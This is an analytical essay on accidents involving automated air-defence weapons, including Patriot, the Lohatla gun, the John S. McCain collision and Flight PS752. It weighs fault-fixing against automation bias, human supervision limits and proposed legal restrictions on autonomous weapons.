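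Defense One (2015) adds that an autonomous system can fail because of how it interacts with an unpredictable environment, even without a programming mistake or misuse by an operator. The false missile track that led to Nathan White's death may be an example. Engineers can correct such a problem once they have seen it, but they have no defect to look for beforehand, so fixing faults offers the least protection against the first accident of this kind.

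### The South African gun

A repair also depends on a correct diagnosis, which can be hard to make even when investigators can inspect the weapon. On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape.

The first reports described a computerised gun out of control. The next day, the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) relayed an account in which the gun swung wildly, sprayed hundreds of explosive shells and stopped only when its magazines were empty. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that the defence force was looking into a possible software glitch, although the force's spokesman assumed that the problem was mechanical. Abroad, the MountainRunner blog post *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* passed on a suggestion that the gun's upgrades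 might have gone through rushed and incomplete checks in the 1990s.

Four days after the accident, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a very different account. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), he said that technicians had just finished repairing the gun and that the fatal burst lasted one-eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports his statement differently, with the gun swinging 90 degrees to the left and firing eight shells in two seconds.

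In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between the hand-drive selector and the gearbox that turns the gun. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests. A month earlier, a soldiers' union had made a similar demand, that the army withdraw such weapons until independent experts had certified them, according to the Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007).

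The board and the police both ruled out software and negligence, but Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence. His information suggested that the gun lacked its end-stops, which should have kept it from swinging outside a set arc and cut its power if it started to. Young had not inspected the gun, but the board's own numbers are consistent with his objection. If ten guns had sheared pins and only one killed anybody, that gun may have differed from the rest in some other way.

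Outsiders cannot settle the matter. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, a later defence minister confirmed that the report was complete, but the ministry considered its findings too sensitive to publish. The case is still useful to anyone who wants to fix faults, because if the army had accepted the early talk of a glitch and rewritten the gun's software, the broken pins would have remained. Despite the headlines, the accident is also poor evidence about autonomous targeting, because on the official account no computer chose those soldiers as targets.

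### Ding's case for starting with procurement

Ding agrees that the decisive faults can be identified, but he thinks investigators usually look for them too late in a weapon's history. In *Machine Failing*, he argues that many software accidents begin years before anyone uses the weapon, when officials and contractors decide what the software should do.

American military software has usually followed a waterfall model. The buyer writes the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, testers examine it, and the armed forces receive it. Each stage begins when the previous one ends. The people who will operate the system first try it near the end, when the basic design is expensive to change. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affected safety were made during concept development, the earliest stage.

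Ding describes three ways in which consulting operators too late causes accidents. Designers who don't hear from operators build confusing controls. They also fail to learn how people will use the system, as when Patriot's programmers assumed that crews would not run it for days at a time. And when operators do report a problem in testing, it may be too late or too expensive to change the design. Ding finds all three in Patriot's history, and he partly attributes the 1988 Aegis shootdown to a missing display indicator.

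His clearest example of bad controls is the steering system of the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain*. On 21 August 2017, the ship turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, the captain had put the navigation system into a backup mode that let crew members at different stations take over the steering, and they became confused about which station controlled each propeller. The controls were on touch screens, with no mechanical throttles that a sailor could feel. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that this design had made the crew's errors more likely.

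Sailors could have warned the designers, because crews regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident and ignored fault warnings because the displays were hard to read. The Navy had not consulted its own specialists in designing equipment for human use. When it surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 it announced that it would add physical throttles and simplify the screens.

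Better procurement would not have removed every cause. Investigators also found that the bridge crew on watch were acutely fatigued and had too little training on the system. Ding replies that the captain habitually used backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions, and that the technical manuals were poor. This is persuasive about the controls but does not explain the fatigue, which came from staff shortages and a heavy workload.

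Ding's contrasting example of success is Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, whose programmers work in short cycles and test each change with users. In August 2021, its planning software scheduled flights for the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul. The operation grew to 2,627 flights, far more than the software could comfortably handle, and the software began to fail. Within 12 hours, the programmers had made several fixes with advice from users. The programme that Kessel Run replaced had involved its users very little even a decade after officials set its requirements.

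The evidence for Ding's theory is thin, as he partly acknowledges. He examines three accidents and one success, all American, because he could get interviews and records in the United States. The success covers a single 17-day mission. A failure of the Kabul software might have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, which is serious but unlike shooting down a friendly jet. Ding also doubts that constant updates would suit nuclear command systems.

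Ding's comparison also leaves out waterfall projects that produced safe systems and user-led projects that ended in accidents, so we cannot tell from his cases how much the method changes the risk. On Patriot, he relies heavily on Hawley, who makes the same complaint about waterfall development, so their views are not fully independent.

Ding probably claims too much about Dhahran as well. He writes that changes in the Army's culture and structure could not have prevented the failure, because the fault lay in the gap between users and contractors. But the Army would have avoided it, even with the faulty code still in place, if it had asked its batteries how long they were running or had sent them a clear order to restart. The theory explains how the fault got into the system more convincingly than why it was still dangerous two weeks after the Army learned of it.

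Even so, Ding gives supporters of fixing faults a better answer to their critics. If the same kinds of defect keep appearing, repairing them one at a time is not enough, and the process that produces them has to be fixed too. This is much harder than correcting a line of code. Ding expects established contractors to resist because they profit from the existing system, and he warns that the Pentagon praises the newer methods more than it uses them.

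### Patriot after 2003, and the faults that remained

The Army made changes after the friendly-fire deaths. Ding mentions software upgrades and changes to how operators interact with the system. The new consent control removed the trap that had caught the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley reports that the Army increased oversight of the decision to engage, added situations like those of 2003 to its training, and taught crews to check why the system had classified a track as it did. He thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted Patriot could be wrong.

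These measures address several of the causes the inquiries identified, but the public descriptions are too general to show whether the Army corrected the classification software. The consent control stops the computer from firing by itself, but it does not correct a wrong symbol on the screen, like the one that misled the crew in the Tornado case.

Critics of the fault-fixing view can point out that some known faults lasted a long time. Tests and exercises had revealed the misclassified tracks and unreliable IFF before the war. Ding quotes an even earlier GAO finding that the Army went ahead with Patriot's production although tests had identified major problems. Hawley also heard of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war.

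A supporter can fairly reply that a fault left unrepaired doesn't show that repair fails. But the proposal is meant to make weapons safe in practice, so it works only if armies act on what they find. The speed of the Dhahran correction suggests that they can do so when a war is on, the error is clear and the change is small. None of those conditions held for Patriot's identification problems before 2003. Fixing them would have involved several services' equipment, and the programme offices, according to Hawley, were judged mainly on schedule and budget.

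Hawley's other evidence is more awkward because it dates from after the repairs. In 2017 he wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested upgraded Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for. By then, the Army had had 14 years since the deaths to get rid of such errors, and strong reason to do so.

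Hawley gives no figures, so a reader cannot tell whether the errors had become rarer, and he does not separate the software's mistakes from the crew's. A supporter of repair could also say that finding an error in a test is a success, provided that someone corrects it before the next war. But the errors Hawley describes appeared in unfamiliar situations, which weakens the case for repair. This pattern suggests that the Army had fixed the particular failures it knew about and that new circumstances produced others of the same kind.

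Hawley does not conclude that engineers should stop trying, and he suspects the technology may be the easiest part of the problem to fix. He has deeper doubts about the job left to the operator once the engineers have finished, which is to watch a system that is nearly always right and recognise the rare occasion when it is wrong.

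## The case that operators cannot intervene in time

Critics doubt that people can reliably supervise an automated weapon, for two reasons. An attack may leave too little time for anyone to judge it, and an operator who has spent the shift watching a screen may respond poorly even with ample warning. Earlier detection would give operators more time, but it would do little for one who is inattentive, out of practice or too trusting of the system.

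### A time budget for a low-flying missile

The shortage of time is easiest to see at sea. A missile skimming the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. The distance at which a radar can first detect it, called the radar horizon, is roughly

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h<sub>1</sub> + √h<sub>2</sub>),

where d is in kilometres and h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the formula gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, reaches the ship in 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 31 seconds.

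The crew can use only part of that time. Suppose the system needs 10 seconds to detect the missile, open a track and classify it, and the interceptor averages 600 metres per second. These are round figures for illustration. If the ship must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres away, the faster missile reaches that distance about 28 seconds after crossing the horizon. The interceptor needs about 3 seconds to fly there, so it must leave by the 25th second. Detection, tracking and classification take the first 10 seconds, which leaves the operator 15.

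Few captains would want to depend on one shot at that range. Trying to hit the missile at 10 kilometres would allow a second attempt, but the interceptor would take 17 seconds to get there.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the radar horizon to the ship | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Left for judgement if the interceptor must hit at 2 km | 72 seconds | 15 seconds |
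| Left for judgement if the interceptor must hit at 10 km | 32 seconds | None (7 seconds short) |

The safer plan fails against the faster missile even if nobody pauses to make a decision. Requiring a person to approve each shot would make the ship lose its second chance to fire, and possibly its first.

But the warning time depends heavily on the heights of the radar and the target. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres has a line of sight to the same missile from about 400 kilometres away. If it could detect the missile that far away and pass the track to the ship, the crew would have more than seven minutes' warning, even at 900 metres per second. Ordinary aircraft also fly much higher than sea-skimming missiles. The Tornado was at about 5,500 metres when Patriot hit it, and an aircraft at that height is above the horizon of the ship's radar from more than 300 kilometres away. The shortage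 of time is a good argument for automatic fire against low, fast missiles, but it explains much less about why crews shoot down aircraft.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of what goes wrong when there is time to act comes from industry. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, examined the work of operators who supervised automated plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers often regard people as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but leave them the tasks that designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary set of leftover tasks, the most important of which are watching for trouble and taking over when it comes.

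Taking over a process requires skills that operators do not practice while monitoring it. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that such skills fade without use, so an expert may have become a beginner again after a long time monitoring. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades if an operator rarely needs it. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person must take over, so the job calls for more skill than usual. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would never have that experience.

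Operators also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's state. An operator who must take over suddenly has had no such preparation and acts on very little information.

Air France Flight 447 shows both problems. When its airspeed indicators froze over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected, and a surprised crew had to fly the aircraft. The junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. According to Breaking Defense, the autopilot would normally have overridden such dangerous inputs, and the pilots had experienced the emergency mode only in simulations. Paul Scharre called supervision by an inattentive operator "the illusion of human judgment" and told the outlet that it was unreasonable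 to expect a person to do nothing 99 per cent of the time and then suddenly intervene.

Bainbridge's deepest objection is that a person asked to monitor a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, then ask a person to check that it has decided correctly. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to review the computer's.

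That claim is slightly too strong for air defence. An operator cannot recompute a track's flight profile, but may have information that the computer lacks, such as when a friendly aircraft is due back. Operators can check the computer's output when they have separate evidence, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little.

Bainbridge suggested remedies including alarms, simulator practice and a short period of manual control in each shift. But she argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. A plant operator can often shut the plant down safely, but an air defence crew has no equivalent option, because holding fire protects a friendly aircraft but may let a missile through.

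*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of later cases, concluded that the ironies she described remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable. The review relied on published and reported cases, so it could not show how common the problems were.

### What the experiments found

Bainbridge based her claim about attention on the work of Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who investigated why wartime radar operators missed signals. In his clock test, servicemen watched a pointer move around a blank dial one small step each second. About a dozen times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once and they had to press a key. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and roughly a quarter in each later half-hour.

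Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person could not keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour. The performance of Mackworth's men clearly declined, but they still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals after that point. A supervisor who misses one error in four is a poor safeguard for a weapon. But an audible alarm can direct a crew to a new threat. The Tornado's attackers certainly noticed the symbol on their screen, and they wrongly believed it.

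Later researchers tested how people monitor a machine that works well most of the time. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most faults. The volunteers also had to catch the faults it missed. The group whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of those faults, while the group whose automation switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about 82 per cent.

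When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the faults the automation missed. The poor results therefore came from steady automation combined with competing work, not simply from an inability to pay attention. Air defence crews also have competing work, such as handling communications, equipment status and other tracks. The finding suggests that a crew could do better if one member's only job were to question the computer.

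Noticing a fault is of little use if the operator then defers to the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the automation.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight with gauges that always worked. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students using only the gauges. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

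In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two scholars of military technology, studied the question using a task closer to weapons use. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. People who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a brief introduction to a weapon's computer could make them trust it too much.

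*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same test, given to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This is evidence against the idea that soldiers are especially likely to obey a machine, and the researchers suggest that military education may have helped.

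They also admit that they cannot prove it. Cadets differ from other people in many ways besides their training. Fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and the median participant finished in 12 minutes. The test measured how rested people respond to advice about an aircraft, which is only part of a crew's job, and it could not measure attention late in a quiet shift.

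Other research also suggests that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments in various fields on people who received advice from AI systems. Several of the experiments that found automation bias used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Of seven studies in which specialists did something close to their real work, three found a much weaker bias and four found none. The survey's explanation is that online workers have little reason to check advice carefully, since they earn more by finishing quickly.

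It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 65 per cent from a student experiment to a Patriot crew. Trained operators know their equipment and know that a mistake can kill, which should make them better supervisors than students. But they also face conditions that no laboratory reproduces and that could make them worse, such as weeks of uneventful shifts, the possibility that a missile is coming for their own radar, and commanders who tell them to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues note that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings, so nobody can say which of these differences matter more. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Repairing the known faults in air defence software brings it closer to the consistently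 accurate kind.

### Hawley's warning

Hawley applied this research to Patriot in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns in Iraq. While working on another project for the Army's air defence school, he read the existing studies of people and automation and concluded that the Army would have trouble with automatic mode. He failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training, and then set out his reasons in an unpublished paper, *The Human Side of Automation*.

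When Major General Vane requested a study of the 2003 accidents, he asked how to make soldiers vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley gave his old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

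Hawley is the only public source for that compliment, and the Army did not publish a version of the paper until 2005. He writes that specialists in his field are very good at predicting what kinds of error people will make with a machine, but very weak at predicting when or how often. His warning was right about the danger, but the Army could not use it to compare how many friendly aircraft it might lose in automatic mode with how many missiles it might miss without that mode.

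Hawley places systems such as Patriot on the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, a phrase from a 2007 book by the design writer Donald Norman. The automation does enough to push people out of active control, but it is not reliable enough to work without them. The operator must stay ready for an event that almost never happens and, when it does, rebuild an understanding of the whole situation and intervene correctly.

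He adds that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated one. Some simple arithmetic shows what this means. Suppose a system wrongly proposes attacks on friendly aircraft at a rate p, and the operator catches a fraction c of these mistakes. The rate of mistaken attacks is then

p × (1 − c).

If the crew approves everything, c is zero and the rate is p, the same as in automatic mode, even though a person authorised every shot. The claim holds only for attacks that the system proposes and the crew accepts. In semi-automatic mode, a crew that panics or freezes can prevent a launch by doing nothing.

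The same formula shows why improving the machine may not make the weapon safer. In an invented example, a system makes 10 mistaken proposals in 10,000 and a wary crew catches 80 per cent of them, so two lead to an attack. Engineers then halve the mistakes to five. If the crew comes to trust the better system and catches only 30 per cent, between three and four mistakes get through. A large enough improvement in the software would outweigh any loss of attention. The Patriot inquiries published no figure for c, so neither Hawley nor the Army can show which effect was larger.

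Hawley is pessimistic about c. He writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such systems, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He also complains that officials claimed to meet the American requirement for "positive human control" with little more than "a warm body" at the console. He still proposes longer and harder training, which suggests he thinks c can be raised, though perhaps not far enough to rely on.

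### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American and allied forces, and was expecting a counterattack. It stationed mobile missile units around the capital but kept the airspace open. The unit's operator mistook the Boeing 737 for a hostile target and fired two missiles from a Tor-M1 (SA-15), a Russian-made short-range system.

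The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) gives the times to within about three seconds:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Seconds after detection |
|---|---|---|
| 02:43:56 | The operator detects the aircraft | 0 |
| 02:44:21 | The operator tries to report it to the coordination centre | 25 |
| 02:44:41 | The operator fires the first missile | 45 |
| 02:44:59 | The first missile's fuse activates | 63 |
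| 02:45:11 | The operator fires the second missile | 75 |
| 02:48:23 | The aircraft hits the ground | 267 |

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The log shows that he had 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft, including 20 after he tried to report it. Time was short, and the operator believed he might be looking at a cruise missile. But Iran's rules did not authorise him to fire unless he reached the coordination centre and obtained an order, so the aircraft would have survived if he had waited. He had another 30 seconds between the two launches and still did not realise his mistake.

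The crew had failed to align his radar correctly with north after the unit was moved, so every target on the display appeared about 107 degrees away from its true direction. The airliner was coming from the airport to the south-east, but the screen showed it approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. Another minute looking at the same screen would not have corrected the error.

The misalignment affected only direction. According to the experts consulted for the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, it should not have changed how the operator saw the aircraft's speed or climb, and a climbing airliner behaves differently from an incoming cruise missile. The Canadian team therefore concluded that the misalignment alone should not have led to a launch. But the team did not know how precisely this unit displayed altitude, so the difference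 may have been less obvious to the operator than this suggests.

Iran and Canada disagree about how long the fault had lasted. Iran's final report said that it arose when the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54 local time, and that the system then stayed on standby until five minutes before the flight took off. The Government of Canada found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert would have left its system on standby. It thought the system had probably been operating for about six hours, during which nine other flights had left the airport. Any flight that left while the fault was present should have appeared in the wrong place, and four of the nine left after the supposed move. If the Canadian team is right, the operator's superiors had many chances to notice the fault during those hours, as well as in the seconds before the launch. But the team was reasoning from normal military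 practice, because Iran did not give it access to the unit's recordings.

Communications also failed, and the operator's message never got through. Hajizadeh blamed jamming or a congested network. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and considered an overloaded system more likely. By Iran's account, a military coordination centre had cleared the flight to start its engines about 20 minutes before the operator detected it. Someone in the air defence network had information that could have saved the aircraft, but either it did not reach the operator or he failed to use it.

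PS752 fits automation bias better than the other human limits that critics describe, although neither report shows what the operator checked besides his display. Declining vigilance is unlikely, since Hajizadeh said that units had their fingers "hovering over buttons". Lack of skill is possible, but the Canadian team had information that the operator might have been an instructor on the system. The case is weak evidence about automatic targeting because a person decided to launch both missiles and, according to the official account, the first fault was a human error in setting up the equipment.

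### When the crew had a minute

One objection is that speed alone cannot explain these failures, because operators made the wrong choice even when they had 45 seconds or more. The operator in Tehran had 45 seconds, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the crew of the USS *Vincennes* had several minutes before the ship destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

The objection is sound, and people who doubt human supervision should accept it. Some accounts of these accidents, such as Hajizadeh's, make the decision sound almost instantaneous, which weakens the case once someone checks the log. Of the accidents so far, the failure to engage the Scud at Dhahran is a better example of a real lack of time, because the battalion commander had only about 20 seconds to react.

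The critics' better answer is that a crew with a minute to act must use part of it to work out what is happening. Bainbridge's plant operators wanted at least a quarter of an hour to understand what their process was doing. A missile crew in the position Vane described begins its minute with a warning on the screen and little sense of what came before.

But this answer makes the case less absolute. If the crew lacked knowledge of the airspace, repairs could supply it, such as a working data link, a list of expected flights or a correctly aligned radar. Better information would probably have saved both the Tornado and PS752, but it would do little for a ship with 15 seconds to stop a supersonic missile. The argument that operators lack time is therefore weakest in the situations where mistakes about friendly aircraft have happened, and strongest against fast missiles, where such mistakes are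 least likely.

Repairs can give an operator better information, but they cannot guarantee that the operator will use it. The students in the 1999 experiment had accurate gauges in front of them but followed the computer's wrong advice about two times in three.

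## The case for limiting the automation

If armed forces cannot count on operators to catch a machine's mistakes, they can limit what the machine may do on its own. Supporters of this approach cite the history of air defence and the damage a faulty weapon can do before anyone stops it.

### How the operator's job shrank

Bode and Watts, who study international relations, argue that the operator's role shrank without any government announcing that it should. Armed forces handed tasks to computers one at a time, and each transfer made sense on its own. In a system like Patriot, the computer does nearly everything up to proposing a target, and the operator only approves or rejects it. But to decide well, the operator must check all the computer's earlier work, usually in seconds, so Bode and Watts call the operators' roles "minimal but impossibly complex".

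They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. During an engagement, the operator cannot deliberate because the system is too fast and its task too complicated. Control has also come to mean less over the decades, because each transfer lowered the standard armed forces considered normal. That lower standard spread as more states bought these weapons. Diplomats might therefore agree on a demanding rule about human control while crews carry on as before, both believing that the rule describes current practice.

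Accidents did not reverse the trend. Bode and Watts find that they led to some changes in operating practice but no deeper reconsideration of whether more automation was desirable. Patriot is an example. After 2003 the Army added a consent control and harder training but kept the automatic mode. A defender of the Army could answer that it kept the mode because people are too slow to direct an engagement against a ballistic missile. Keeping it may have been a deliberate decision, made in discussions that outsiders rarely see.

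Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful human control, which they want international law to impose as hard limits:

- **Functional understanding.** Operators know how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, for instance in classifying tracks.
- **Situational understanding.** They know enough about what is happening around them.
- **Capacity to scrutinise.** They can question the machine's choice of target instead of trusting it too much.

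Operators should also be able to abort an attack. The accidents show why each condition matters. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown apparently did not know or remember what readying a launcher would do. The crew that fired on the Tornado lacked a picture of the surrounding airspace, and the Army had trained them to trust the system.

Better manuals, data links and training would do much to meet the first two conditions, so supporters of fault-fixing could accept both. Scrutiny is harder to ensure because it takes time. If a ship's crew has 15 seconds to stop a supersonic missile, nobody can examine the computer's choice properly, however good the training. Read strictly, the condition would rule out automatic fire when it is most useful.

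This is awkward for Bode and Watts because they support the treaty that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants, but the Campaign accepted in 2020 that Phalanx seems to remain under meaningful human control. Bode and Watts think control at the moment of use matters most, and a Phalanx gun in automatic mode gives its crew very little of it. A treaty could still permit the gun by counting the decision to switch it on as human control, but that standard would be looser than theirs.

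### Whether four failures support a general claim

The catalogue of 28 systems shows which tasks militaries have automated. Bode and Watts take their evidence of how people perform in those systems from a close study of four that shot down the wrong aircraft: Patriot, the Aegis system that destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, the launcher that destroyed Flight PS752, and the launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014.

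Studying only failures cannot show how often supervision fails. When a crew correctly refuses to fire on an airliner, there is no wreckage and no public inquiry. Suppose a type of weapon has made two mistaken attacks. Its operators may have approved the only two mistaken attacks it ever proposed, or they may have stopped 198 out of 200. The accident record would be the same, even though the operators caught none of the mistakes in the first case and 99% of them in the second.

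The four cases also differ in how much automation affected the outcome. A less automated weapon might well have destroyed PS752 too, since a person fired both missiles. Showing that automation made matters worse would require comparing these systems with others that leave more of the work to people, or following one system as computers took over its tasks. The catalogue is a start, but it records only what the machines can do, so it cannot be used to measure how well crews supervise them.

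Even so, a few well-documented cases are enough to support the more cautious part of the argument, Bode and Watts's claim that control has become meaningless "in some situations". The failures involved two American designs and two Soviet or Russian ones, so they cannot all be explained by a quirk of one manufacturer or one army. They are a good reason to distrust any claim that a weapon is under control merely because someone sits at the console, but they are a weaker basis for a general legal limit, which also requires some idea of how many attacks the limit would prevent and how many missiles it would let through.

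### How much damage a faulty weapon can do

Another argument for restriction is based on how much harm a failure could do, rather than how often supervision fails. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do between starting to fail and being corrected. This depends on how dangerous the task is, where the weapon is doing it, and how long the correction takes.

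In semi-automatic mode, the pause for approval gives the operator a chance to notice that something is wrong. Automatic mode has no such pause, and if nobody can step in, the weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Weapons of the same type share software, so many could fail together.

Suppose a battery has 16 missiles and a fault makes it attack a friendly aircraft every 30 seconds. The number of mistaken attacks is the rate of fire multiplied by the time until someone stops the battery, up to 16.

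| Type of control | When the attacks stop | Mistaken attacks by one battery | By ten batteries with the same fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each attack | After the first mistake | 1 | 10 |
| Operator can veto | After 3 minutes | 6 | 60 |
| Nobody can intervene | After 8 minutes, with no missiles left | 16 | 160 |

The top row assumes that the operator recognises the mistake after one shot. The operator in Tehran did not, and launched a second missile at the airliner 30 seconds after the first. Scharre acknowledges that people make mistakes too, but his argument works only if operators notice some of the machine's mistakes before the machine would stop by itself.

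None of the accidents described so far was a runaway failure of this kind. Each Patriot shootdown destroyed a single aircraft, and according to the official account, the South African gun fired only a short burst. Mass fratricide is therefore, as Scharre presents it, a warning about what could happen with more autonomous weapons.

His reasoning does suggest a kind of limit that works even when the operator is inattentive. If a battery's automatic mode switched itself off after two engagements and stayed off until someone turned it back on, the 6 and the 16 in the table would both fall to 2. Engineers could also limit the mode by time or by area. But any of these limits might also stop the battery in the middle of a real attack.

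Scharre thinks militaries could already use some autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles, or undersea where there are no civilians, if they tightly limited where and how long the weapons operated. He does not call for a ban. He prefers to combine human and machine decision-making wherever possible, and he wants commanders to weigh the danger of a runaway weapon against the disadvantage of waiting for a person. He thanks Hawley for comments on the paper, so their views are not entirely independent.

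### The limits on offer

The mildest proposal is to keep automatic mode for missiles and forbid it against aircraft. The Army's first guidance for Patriot came close to this rule. The rule protects an aircraft only if the computer has recognised it as an aircraft. It would not have prevented either of the 2003 shootdowns, because both times the system reported a missile.

Limits on targets, area and duration offer better protection because some of them don't depend on how the system classifies a target. A commander could permit automatic fire only during a warned attack, or forbid it in a corridor that friendly aircraft use to return to base. Patriot had settings for restricted airspace as early as 1987. Commanders still have to choose sensible boundaries and keep them up to date. The procedures for returning aircraft in 2003 were also written limits, but the planners who drew them up had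 ignored where the Patriot batteries were.

Some writers would limit automation by environment. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he authorised fire, and two of his own men were wounded. He still opposes leaving such decisions to machines in close ground combat, where he thinks they lack the judgement to interpret what people are doing. He is more relaxed about automation on the open ocean, at high altitude and in "structured airspace", because he considers the sky uncluttered and predictable.

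Patriot's record in Kuwait and Iraq in 2003 complicates that distinction. The coalition had carefully structured the airspace with corridors and identification codes, but Patriot still mistook friendly jets for missiles, or false tracks for real ones. The sky is simpler than a street in wartime, but it may still be too complex for the automation to be reliable when thousands of friendly aircraft are crossing it.

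A stricter proposal would bar weapons that their users cannot understand or predict. Bode and Watts's condition on functional understanding supports it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, spoke to members of the US Congress in September 2026. He wanted policymakers to pay less attention to how autonomous a system is and more to whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, Defense News' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reported.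 Reliance on statistical inference matters because a small change in such a system's input can greatly change its output.

A ban on incomprehensible weapons is hard to apply because whether a weapon can be understood depends on its crew as well as its design. The engineers who built Patriot presumably understood its automatic mode, but the tactical director apparently did not. A regulator would have to examine the crew's training as well as the weapon, and do so again whenever the software or the crew changed.

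The coalition seeking a treaty, now known as Stop Killer Robots, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes this position and adds that the UN human rights office also favours prohibiting weapons that target people. Such a ban would probably not cover Patriot, which targets missiles and aircraft rather than people, even when the aircraft have people aboard.

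| Limit | Supporters | Likely effect on the accidents of 2003 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
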